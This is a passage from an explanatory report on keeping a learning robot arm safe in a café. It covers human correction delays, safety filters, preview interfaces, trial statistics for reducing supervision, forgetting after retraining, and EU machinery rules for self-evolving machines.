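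One second is also optimistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking over from automated cars, reports an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds the mug would travel 1.36 metres, which is longer than the whole detour round the laptop. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with something else, so a barista serving customers would probably be slow. Cars also often alert the driver, but an arm that hasn't detected its mistake won't alert the barista.

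Deciding whether to step in can be the slowest part of a correction. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot that was stuck against a wall. Waiting is sensible when the robot is standing still, but if it is carrying coffee towards a keyboard, the coffee could spill before the person acts.

A remote operator's commands also take time to arrive. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot over a delayed link, and their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds of delay. The mug arm would travel another 15 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay.

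Many neural policies lengthen the delay further because they plan a block of actions at a time and carry out part of it before using new camera images. A typical setting is 20 actions a second, with a new plan after every ten. If someone reaches across the table just after a block begins, the arm can move 25 centimetres before the policy responds. A person can take direct control at once, but a correction that works through the policy, such as pointing to a different target, has to wait for the next plan. Jiang, Wang and colleagues write in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy* that most methods for steering a policy during use have this limitation, which makes them too slow for avoiding obstacles.

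A late correction also teaches the robot less, because it leaves the original mistake uncorrected, as with the badly held portafilter. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of takeovers with different delays. A trained policy acted as the supervisor. The humanoid trained on the most delayed takeovers failed about three times as often as the one trained on prompt takeovers.

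To address this, the researchers ask supervisors afterwards how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". If a supervisor took over during a stretch of driving, it must have been worse than one that an equally strict or stricter supervisor let pass. From many such comparisons, the method learns a cost function for the moments before a takeover. In simulated highway driving with human supervisors, 34% of the method's test runs ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The method's rate was 58% when the researchers used rough labels instead of the supervisors' own.

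### Which errors a correction can undo

A correction can fix errors such as carrying the mug 4 centimetres too high or passing on the inconvenient side, but it can't undo spilling coffee into a keyboard or hitting someone in the face.

An error can become irreversible well before any harm is visible. If the laptop is 40 centimetres away when the arm turns towards it, and the arm travels 56 centimetres before a person can stop it, the person can no longer prevent the spill. For each hazard, an engineer can therefore compare how far the arm has to move from a likely error to the harm with how far it moves before a person can stop it. If the first distance is shorter, the protection has to be in place beforehand. At 0.5 metres a second, this applies to nearly every hazard on an ordinary café table.

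An arm can also practise with an empty mug and a dead laptop, so that it makes the same mistakes harmlessly, although it won't learn how a full mug behaves.

### Speed and force limits

The simplest protection is to move slowly.

| Speed limit | Travel before stopping, 1 s human delay | Travel before stopping, 2.72 s human delay | Time for the 1.1 m detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 56 cm | 142 cm | 2.2 s |
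| 0.25 m/s | 27 cm | 70 cm | 4.4 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 10 cm | 27 cm | 11 s |

Halving the speed also cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but a slower arm makes fewer attempts to learn from. If picking up the mug, putting it down and resetting the table take 10 seconds in total, the arm makes about 295 practice trips an hour at 0.5 metres a second and about 171 at 0.1.

A force limit caps how hard the arm can press. Under impedance control with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, for example, a hand that holds the arm 5 centimetres off its path feels 20 newtons. A cap at that level protects someone whose hand gets trapped against the table. It doesn't protect the laptop, because coffee can spill without the arm pressing on anything. It also rules out tasks that need a firmer push, such as locking a portafilter into an espresso machine, however much the robot practises.

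### Filters that act only near a hazard

A speed limit slows every trip, including those that go nowhere near a laptop. A safety filter intervenes only when the arm moves towards a hazard that somebody has described. Engineers often build one from a *control barrier function*, a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the rule that the mug must stay 10 centimetres from the laptop, with $d$ as the horizontal distance in metres, it could be

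$$h = d - 0.10$$

The filter then allows only motions that satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is how fast the margin is changing and $\gamma$ is a constant that the engineer picks. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 per second. When the mug is 35 centimetres from the laptop, the margin is 0.25, so the mug may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second. At 20 centimetres it may approach at 0.2, and at 10 centimetres it may not approach at all. The margin can shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so a mug that starts on the safe side stays there.

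Many times a second, the filter looks for the permitted motion $u$ that is closest to the one the policy asked for:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

Suppose the mug is 20 centimetres from the laptop and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 metres a second towards the laptop and 0.3 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the laptop to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The guarantee therefore holds whatever velocity the policy outputs.

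*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested almost exactly this case. People remotely steered a real arm that held a cup of water near a laptop and some books. With no filter, the arm broke at least one safety constraint in 59.4% of time steps. An ordinary filter that only prevents collisions reduced this to 41.9%, because the empty space above a laptop is not an obstacle. A filter that also included rules such as "no water above the laptop" reduced it to zero, as it did for every other combination of objects tested. A rate as high as 59% suggests that the operators steered towards hazards to test the filter, so these rates are a poor guide to how often accidents happen in normal use.

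The guarantee holds only if the arm can do what the filter requires. If the engineer sets $\gamma$ to 10, the filter allows full speed until the mug is 5 centimetres from the limit, but the arm needs 6 centimetres to stop. More generally, as Chauhan and Garg (2026) describe in *BarrierFormer*, a filter that checks only the present step can let a robot reach a position where no safe action remains. Checking several steps ahead avoids this, but it takes more computation and a good model of how the robot moves. They instead train a network to satisfy the condition along its own predicted path. This makes it fast, but no filter checks the network's output during use.

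For an arm with limited braking, an engineer can also write the condition in terms of acceleration, as Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, do for a flying robot:

$$\ddot h \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot h$$

With both constants at 4, a mug with 25 centimetres of margin that approaches at 0.5 metres a second must already decelerate at 1 m/s² or more, which the arm can manage.

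A rule about the mug also doesn't stop the arm's elbow from hitting someone. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) proves that a filter can protect the whole arm by checking points spread over its surface, as long as it treats every obstacle as extending further on every side by the distance between the points. If the points are 2 centimetres apart, the filter treats a gap between two objects as 4 centimetres narrower than it is.

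### Hazards that nobody described

A filter can enforce only the constraints it is given. Brunke and colleagues get these constraints from a language model, GPT-4o. Software builds a 3D map of the table from 50 to 200 camera images and labels the objects. It then queries the model about one pair of objects at a time, for example whether a cup of water may pass above a laptop, and takes the majority answer over several tries.

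On a test set of more than 50 constraints, this method found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so the results may be worse in a new kitchen. Incorrect constraints mostly make the arm unnecessarily cautious, which is better than missing a real hazard, but an arm that avoids napkins as carefully as laptops will be slow.

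The missing hazards are harder to deal with. The software gives each object the closest label from a fixed list, so an object that isn't on the list gets a wrong name and possibly the wrong rules. The scenes were static, so the map would be out of date as soon as a customer put down a phone. The rule against tilting the cup is a penalty that the filter weighs against other aims, so the robot could still tilt it. Chauhan and Garg's simulated robots can't detect anything beyond the range of their laser sensors.

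A zero violation rate therefore covers only the hazards on the list. The arm could still pour coffee into an open handbag, drag a cable off the table or move its elbow into the path of someone carrying a hot pan. Engineers can prevent some of these accidents by treating every unrecognised object as fragile, but this makes the arm take more detours. They depend on slow speeds and on people to prevent the rest.

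### What protection costs the learner

A filter can also hinder learning by trial and error. Suppose the mug is 20 centimetres from the laptop and the policy tries approaching at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres a second on different trips. The filter reduces all three speeds to 0.2, so the trips go equally well. The robot gets no sign that 0.3 was the better choice and may keep choosing speeds that the filter has to reduce. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this slows learning, and that sudden switches between the policy and a backup controller make learning less stable.

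Their alternative blends the policy's action $a$ with one from a safe backup controller:

$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises towards 1 as the danger grows. If the backup action is to stop and $\lambda$ is 0.6, a requested speed of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a requested 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the robot can still tell the two apart. The random variation that the robot uses to explore also shrinks to 40%, so the robot is less likely to enter the hazard by accident. The method worked in simulated control tasks and on a real cart that balances a pole. Its blending rule aims to make unsafe actions unlikely but does not rule them out, though it allows a hard override as a fallback. Someone has to design a controller that is safe everywhere, which is much easier for a cart than for an arm in a café.

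None of this applies when a person steers the robot to record demonstrations. In a small user study by Brunke and colleagues, people moved 132 bottles an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

Cautious planning has a different drawback. An arm that is unsure how much weight to give to avoiding the laptop, and plans for the worst plausible value, goes round the laptop from the first trip. Nobody then has a reason to push the arm, so it gets little evidence about whether the detour is necessary and may keep travelling 1.1 metres instead of 0.8. It could ask, or try the direct path with an empty mug.

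In simulation, a robot can safely learn from mistakes that could break a laptop on a real table. Zhu and colleagues let their simulated cars drive unsupervised and labelled every crash as the worst kind of error. With those runs, 34% of test drives ended badly, compared with 50% without them.

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to teach a robot to fit prefabricated windows with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. A person controlled the robot for only 12 to 15 minutes of the three hours of training, and the robot then seated every window. They don't present this result as a guarantee for building sites, where openings differ from the drawings. A simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody modelled, so it has the same limitation as the filter.

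### Showing the motion before it happens

If a person can see what the robot is about to do, they can start correcting it before it makes an error. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system in which the operator wears a headset and sees two coloured trails over the real table. The trails show where the tips of the gripper will go during the next 1.5 seconds. The policy makes a new plan every half second, so each movement appears between 1 and 1.5 seconds before it happens. At 0.5 metres a second, that is 50 to 75 centimetres of warning, roughly the distance the arm travels before an alert supervisor can stop it. Someone who needs 2.72 seconds of warning would not have enough. The preview can also change, because each new plan replaces the rest of the old one.

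PHIL also learns from the motions that the person prevented. While the operator steers, the policy keeps planning without acting. The system pairs each rejected plan $A^-$ with what the robot actually did over the next 1.5 seconds, $A^+$, and trains the policy to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the policy's ordinary imitation error for a motion, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the two motions are compared. With a $\beta$ of 5, errors of 0.9 for the rejected plan and 0.5 for the correction give a loss of 0.13. If the errors are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the policy towards the correction.

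In tests on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five corrected runs per condition, PHIL averaged 70.3% success, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger without a preview. With a pretrained vision-language-action model, PHIL averaged 76.9% and HG-DAgger 57.8%.

Those comparisons change both the preview and the training method at once. When the researchers kept HG-DAgger's copying and added only the preview, success rose on two tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on one. With PHIL's training method, the preview raised success on all four tasks, for example from 36% to 68% on the towel task. PHIL's method did badly when the researchers mixed corrections made with and without a preview, succeeding in none of the 25 trials on a cooking task.

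Previewed takeovers most clearly reduced needless recoveries, in which a robot backs off and tries again although nothing has gone wrong. Robots that copied ordinary takeovers did this 214 times in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 times for robots that copied previewed takeovers. Ordinary takeovers often began after a mistake, so the robots learned the recovery along with the task. Fewer unnecessary movements also make a robot safer around hot coffee.

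People may not act on a preview, however. Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, asked 33 people to tell a robot which object to put on which plate and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot had eyes on a screen, and in one version they reflected whatever the robot was attending to, so the wrong plate appeared in them before the arm moved there. With the reflections, people stopped the robot 0.85 seconds earlier on average. But most of those who seemed to notice the wrong plate early still waited until the arm's movement confirmed the mistake. The few who didn't wait stopped the robot about 10 seconds sooner. Nobody had explained the eyes to them, so a short introduction might help.

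### Corrections that cause harm

A correction can also be dangerous. MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?* gives the example of a robot that, after a correction, reaches the box the person wants but knocks books off the shelf on the way. A nudge can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covers, where the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong.

*Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on a real arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had learned to put a bowl in the microwave or the sink, and a person tried to switch it from one action to another by moving the arm or clicking on a camera image. "Valid" in the table means the arm carried out its action successfully and in a workable order.

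| Method | Did what the person wanted | Valid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Moving the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |
| Clicking, with simple guidance | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Clicking, with repeated sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |

Moving the arm by hand was the best way to get it to follow the person's intent, but the arm completed the task least often with this method. In 59% of attempts, it tried to do what the person wanted but failed.

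Both clicking methods steer the policy while it turns noise into a motion. Simple guidance adds a pull towards the clicked point at each step, so the result is roughly a sum of what the policy would do and what the person indicated. Repeated sampling applies the same pull several times at each noise level, which brings the result closer to a product. Suppose the policy has learned to pass the laptop on the left or right with equal probability and never to cross it, and the person's click scores 0.1 for passing left, 0.6 for crossing and 0.3 for passing right. Averaging the two gives a 30% chance of crossing the laptop. Multiplying them and rescaling gives no chance of crossing, 25% for left and 75% for right, so the arm usually takes the learned path that best fits the click.

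In a simulated maze, where people's sketches could run through walls, repeated sampling brought the robot's paths much closer to the sketches while collisions stayed at 1%. Simple guidance raised collisions to 6%. In a block-stacking simulation, steering through the whole process made the robot follow the person 86% of the time, but it succeeded only 15% of the time. Switching the steering off halfway let it follow the person 83% of the time and succeed 84% of the time, so most of the conflict between following the person and succeeding came from steering the fine details of the motion. Zou and colleagues' adjustable noise level gives similar control.

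In the kitchen comparison, people who moved the arm by hand didn't get the better sampling method, so the results don't show how well the two would work together. Wang and colleagues left a proper user study to later work. They also list slow sampling as a limitation, which matters when someone is trying to prevent a spill. A motion counts as "valid" if it resembles the demonstrations, so if people carried coffee over the laptop when they recorded them, the method will treat that path as acceptable.

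A stop command should bypass the arm's policy and take effect at once, though a robot that is holding something may need to do more than halt. The robot in the *Mirror Eyes* study first puts down whatever it is holding. A change of direction can go through sampling, but a takeover should still pass through the safety filter, since people can steer into hazards too. In Zhang and Tron's gentler version, the operator feels the filter's correction as a force on the controls and can override it. This helps when the operator can see a hazard or an exception that the filter doesn't account for, but the filter can then no longer guarantee safety.

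### What studies record about harm

Studies that train real robots under human supervision mostly report how often the robot succeeds and how much help it needs. The PHIL experiments measured task success, stages completed and needless recoveries. Amin and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, report takeovers without separating those that corrected a clumsy grasp from those that narrowly prevented a spill.

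The closest thing to a safety record comes from the bottle-moving study by Brunke and colleagues, in which people broke a constraint 5% of the time without the filter and never with it. At 120 bottles an hour, people working without the filter spent about 1.5 seconds per bottle in a position the researchers considered unsafe. Crash rates are available for the simulated cars, where a crash does no harm.

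None of these figures is an accident rate, so a café owner can't use them to estimate how many laptops an arm will ruin while it learns. The owner can collect the missing numbers by logging spills, unexpected contacts, every time the filter overrides the policy, and the arm's working hours. The overrides are especially useful because they happen far more often than accidents and show where the policy would have gone without the filter.

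## Deciding when supervision can be reduced

Staff who corrected the mug arm 12 times an hour in its first week may correct it only 3 times an hour two months later. The owner will be tempted to stop paying someone to watch it. But the number of corrections depends on the people as well as on the arm:

$$\text{corrections} = \text{errors} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share acted on}$$

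Three corrections an hour could mean that the arm makes three errors and staff correct them all, or that it still makes 12, of which staff notice six and correct three.

People miss errors even when watching is their only job, like the group that overlooked about one in nine needed corrections. Staff will also look up less often after two months of mostly uneventful trips. Some people stop correcting the robot. A barista who has pressed the mug down forty times without lasting effect may accept that the arm carries it too high. Others adapt to the robot, for example by moving laptops to another table before the arm sets off. Adaptation is hard to spot because the trips go well until a new employee doesn't move a laptop.

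Calls for help have a similar weakness. They become rarer when the arm has fewer problems, but also when it gets worse at detecting them.

### Checking the runs that nobody corrected

The owner can estimate how many errors staff miss by auditing a random sample of uncorrected trips. Suppose the arm made 1,000 trips in a month and staff corrected 20. Someone who wasn't supervising then watches recordings of 100 of the other 980 and finds 3 that needed correcting. That suggests about 29 of the 980 needed correcting, so staff caught only 20 of roughly 49 errors. The sample is small, so the true number missed could be anywhere from 6 to 83, but even 6 would be nearly a quarter of all the errors.

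An audit covers only the conditions that came up in the café. Before reducing supervision, an engineer should stage others, such as a laptop in an unusual place, a glass cup, evening light or a dummy hand reaching across the table. The arm can make these trips with an empty mug and a broken laptop, and nobody should step in, because a correction hides what the arm would have done alone. Whoever built the arm will tend to stage conditions they already thought of, so it helps to have somebody else arrange the table.

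### How many clean trials are enough

If the arm fails on a fraction $p$ of trips, and the trips are independent, the chance of $n$ trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 trips a year |
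|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years |

An arm that has just passed 300 trials without a failure could still fail 100 times a year if it does 10,000 tasks, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If it fails once in $n$ trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/$n$, so supporting a failure rate of at most 1% takes about 474 trials. With two failures, it takes about 630.

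Most robot studies use far fewer trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only 83.2%. (The 3/$n$ rule gives 85%, partly because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which is stricter.)

The survey also warns that robot trials may not be independent, since they often share a set-up, an operator or one continuous session. Suppose the 300 trips came from ten mornings of 30 trips each, and the results within a morning have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the light and the tables stay the same. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

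$$1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.1 = 3.9$$

That leaves the equivalent of 77 independent trips, which raises the bound from 1% to about 3.9%. For the same reason, the 13 hours of uninterrupted espresso-making that Amin and colleagues report are weaker evidence about rare failures than the same number of drinks made on different days in different cafés would be.

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for putting the mug down off-centre, but not for pouring hot coffee on someone. Even three years of accident-free trips at one café would only support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which is not low enough for harm that serious. An owner therefore has to rely on a safety filter and speed limits to protect against the worst accidents, and use trials to check that those safeguards work.

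### What an update does to the count

Clean trials count for less once an engineer has retrained the network, because the old policy produced them. They are still some evidence, since the new network starts from the old one and will usually behave much like it, but only testing can show how similar the two are. An owner who retrains every week collects about 190 trips between updates. If the count restarts each time, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below about 1.6%, however many years the arm works.

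An arm with a cost function is easier to recheck after its weights change. The engineer can have a computer replan the last 1,000 trips with the old and new weights, then look only at the trips that differ.

Training a robot on new tasks can make it much worse at earlier ones. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught a pretrained model five tasks on a real robot arm, one after another, without returning to the earlier data. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion. Models trained on one task each averaged 86.9, while the model that learned all five in turn averaged 31.4, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. It scored 85 on the last task, the same as the model trained on that task alone, so testing only the newest task would not have revealed the problem.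 On five two-arm tasks, the model trained in sequence averaged 38.3, against 88.0 for separate models.

The remedy is *experience replay*, which mixes stored examples of the old tasks into each new round of training. With it, the average rose to 97.2 on both sets of tasks. Storing 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent any loss on average, but the model also had to be trained on them often. When only 5% of the training batches came from these recordings, earlier tasks lost about 21 points each.

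*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) sounds more optimistic, but its simulated results support the same main point. In one benchmark, the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on earlier tasks fell by about 75 percentage points without replay, and by less than one point with 20% of the data stored for replay. Pretraining did reduce how much old data the engineer has to keep. With 2% stored, pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points, while smaller networks trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Skills that seemed lost also came back after a little more training on them.

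Retraining on a narrow set of examples can also weaken a robot's response to instructions. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube made a model rely more on its camera images and less on the instructions. An arm retrained only on mug corrections might fetch a mug when asked for a napkin. In a simulation from the same paper, the model reached 93% success on new tasks, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. Adding the robot's own recorded runs of the old tasks to the training data helped, but in a second set-up it raised success on those tasks only from 21.4% to 36.0%.

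Teaching robots whole new tasks, as these experiments did, changes them more than adding corrections to a task they already know, so weekly retraining will probably do less damage. But learning from corrections can still do some, as when RLT made a pretrained model worse at plugging in a phone charger. The engineer should store examples of everything the arm can do, run a fixed set of tests on the old skills before each release, and keep the previous policy ready to restore.

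### Telling a better policy from a lucky one

Those tests have to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. If each makes 20 attempts, the worse one will match or beat the better one about three times in ten. *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per policy as the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

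Engineers can run fewer trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but only with a test designed for early stopping. Running an ordinary 5% test at five points and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. A *sequential test* sets a stricter threshold at each check to keep the total risk at 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for comparing two robot policies, called STEP, which adapts the number of trials to how hard the policies are to tell apart. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test of this kind, used with 10 to 50 trials, reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without making more errors.

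Counting partial success reduces testing further, because recording that the arm picked up the mug but dropped it at the coaster gives more information than recording only "failed". *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with early stopping, and reports up to 70% less testing than standard methods with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% less than the best sequential tests that count only success and failure. Partial scores are useful for choosing between two policies, but a policy can score better on average and still spill more often, so the owner should count hazardous errors separately.

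STEP also tests whether the new policy is better than the old one, but an owner deciding whether to release an update mostly needs to know that it isn't much worse. Finding no evidence that it is worse doesn't show this, because a test with few trials seldom detects a difference. The engineer can instead choose a tolerable loss in advance and test whether the actual loss is smaller. If both policies succeed 96% of the time, about 190 trials of each give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points. At the arm's full speed of 295 practice trips an hour, each policy's trials take about 40 minutes.

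### Releasing the arm in stages

An owner can put these pieces together by reducing supervision in steps, with the condition for each step written down beforehand.

| Stage | Supervision | Condition for moving up | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full watching | One person per arm, with no other work | 300 trips without a hazardous error, and all staged tests passed | – |
| Help on request | Someone nearby, whom the arm calls | 3,000 trips without a hazardous error that the arm failed to report | Any unreported hazardous error, or a change to the room that nobody has tested |
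| Spot checks | Someone reviews 60 random trips a month | – | Any hazardous error, or any retraining |

These numbers suit an arm whose worst likely error, with its safeguards working, is a spill on a table. They should be larger for an arm that could do more harm, such as one that pours boiling water.

Finding errors that the arm failed to report means reviewing all 3,000 recordings, which takes only 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each. After that, a monthly sample of 60 trips is enough to detect a sharp decline in performance. If errors rise to 5% of trips, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. If they rise only to 1%, the chance is 45%, so the decline may go unnoticed for a month or two.

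If the arm passes the tests on its old skills after retraining, it can return to receiving help only on request. Otherwise, it returns to constant supervision.

After a failure, the owner should count all trips since the last update, including the failures, and require 474 trips if there has been one failure or 630 if there have been two. If the owner instead restarted the count after each failure and waited for 300 clean trips in a row, an unreliable arm would eventually pass. An arm that fails on 1% of trips has only a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but with unlimited restarts it would pass after about 1,900 trips on average, or ten weeks. A new count is justified if the engineer fixes the cause of a failure, because that is an update.

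### European rules for machines that change after sale

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU will have to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction in July 2023 changed the date. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary written before the correction, still gives 14 January.

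Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements. Several concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, and others apply to every machine's control system.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the mug arm |
|---|---|
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space | The maker defines the table area and the jobs, and no amount of learning extends them |
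| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to maintain its safety | Staff can always stop the arm or take control |
| Safety software must be able to record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year | The safety filter logs when and why it overrode the policy |
| Logs of interventions and of new safety software versions must cover five years after each upload | The maker can show which version ran on a given day |
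| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during learning | A push can lower the mug but can't raise the speed limit near people |

The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

Two other provisions weaken the case for making constant supervision permanent. Emergency stops must be a backup to other safeguards, so a person ready to press the button can't be the main protection. Makers must also reduce operators' fatigue and stress, and must consider the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

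Retraining the arm after sale could count as a *substantial modification*. Whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment, unless they are a private user changing their own machine for their own use. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either adding guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety control system, or taking extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

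Weekly retraining on corrections would therefore rarely count as a substantial modification, especially if the maker planned for it. A café that retrained its arm to slice bread, and had to add a guard wired into the safety controls, probably would have made one. Even an update well short of this legal threshold can make the arm worse at carrying coffee, so complying with the law doesn't remove the need to test again.

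The regulation also requires a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has approved to assess products, to independently check machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have self-evolving behaviour. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, manufacturers can't avoid this check for products in that part of the list by following published standards. But the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) explains that when such a system is built into a machine, the body assesses only that system. If the mug arm's policy learns but a fixed filter keeps it safe, the filter is probably outside this category, though it may be inside if it relies on a neural network to recognise people.

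The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most deployed AI systems have fixed parameters, but thinks the regulation may be concerned with what a system can do as well as when it learns. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide. Its expert group has approved four chapters, but the drafters have not yet agreed on the part about AI safety functions, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page updated on 11 November 2026.

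Until this summer, makers of such machines also expected to comply directly with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including some safety components of products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where these requirements apply directly, to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Guidance from before July may still describe the old arrangement, as one of the notified bodies' sheets does.

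The Omnibus postpones the AI safeguards for machinery and moves them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements there that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they apply, makers of learning robots have to meet the current Annex III. The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. This monitoring and reporting could eventually provide some of the accident data that laboratory studies leave out.
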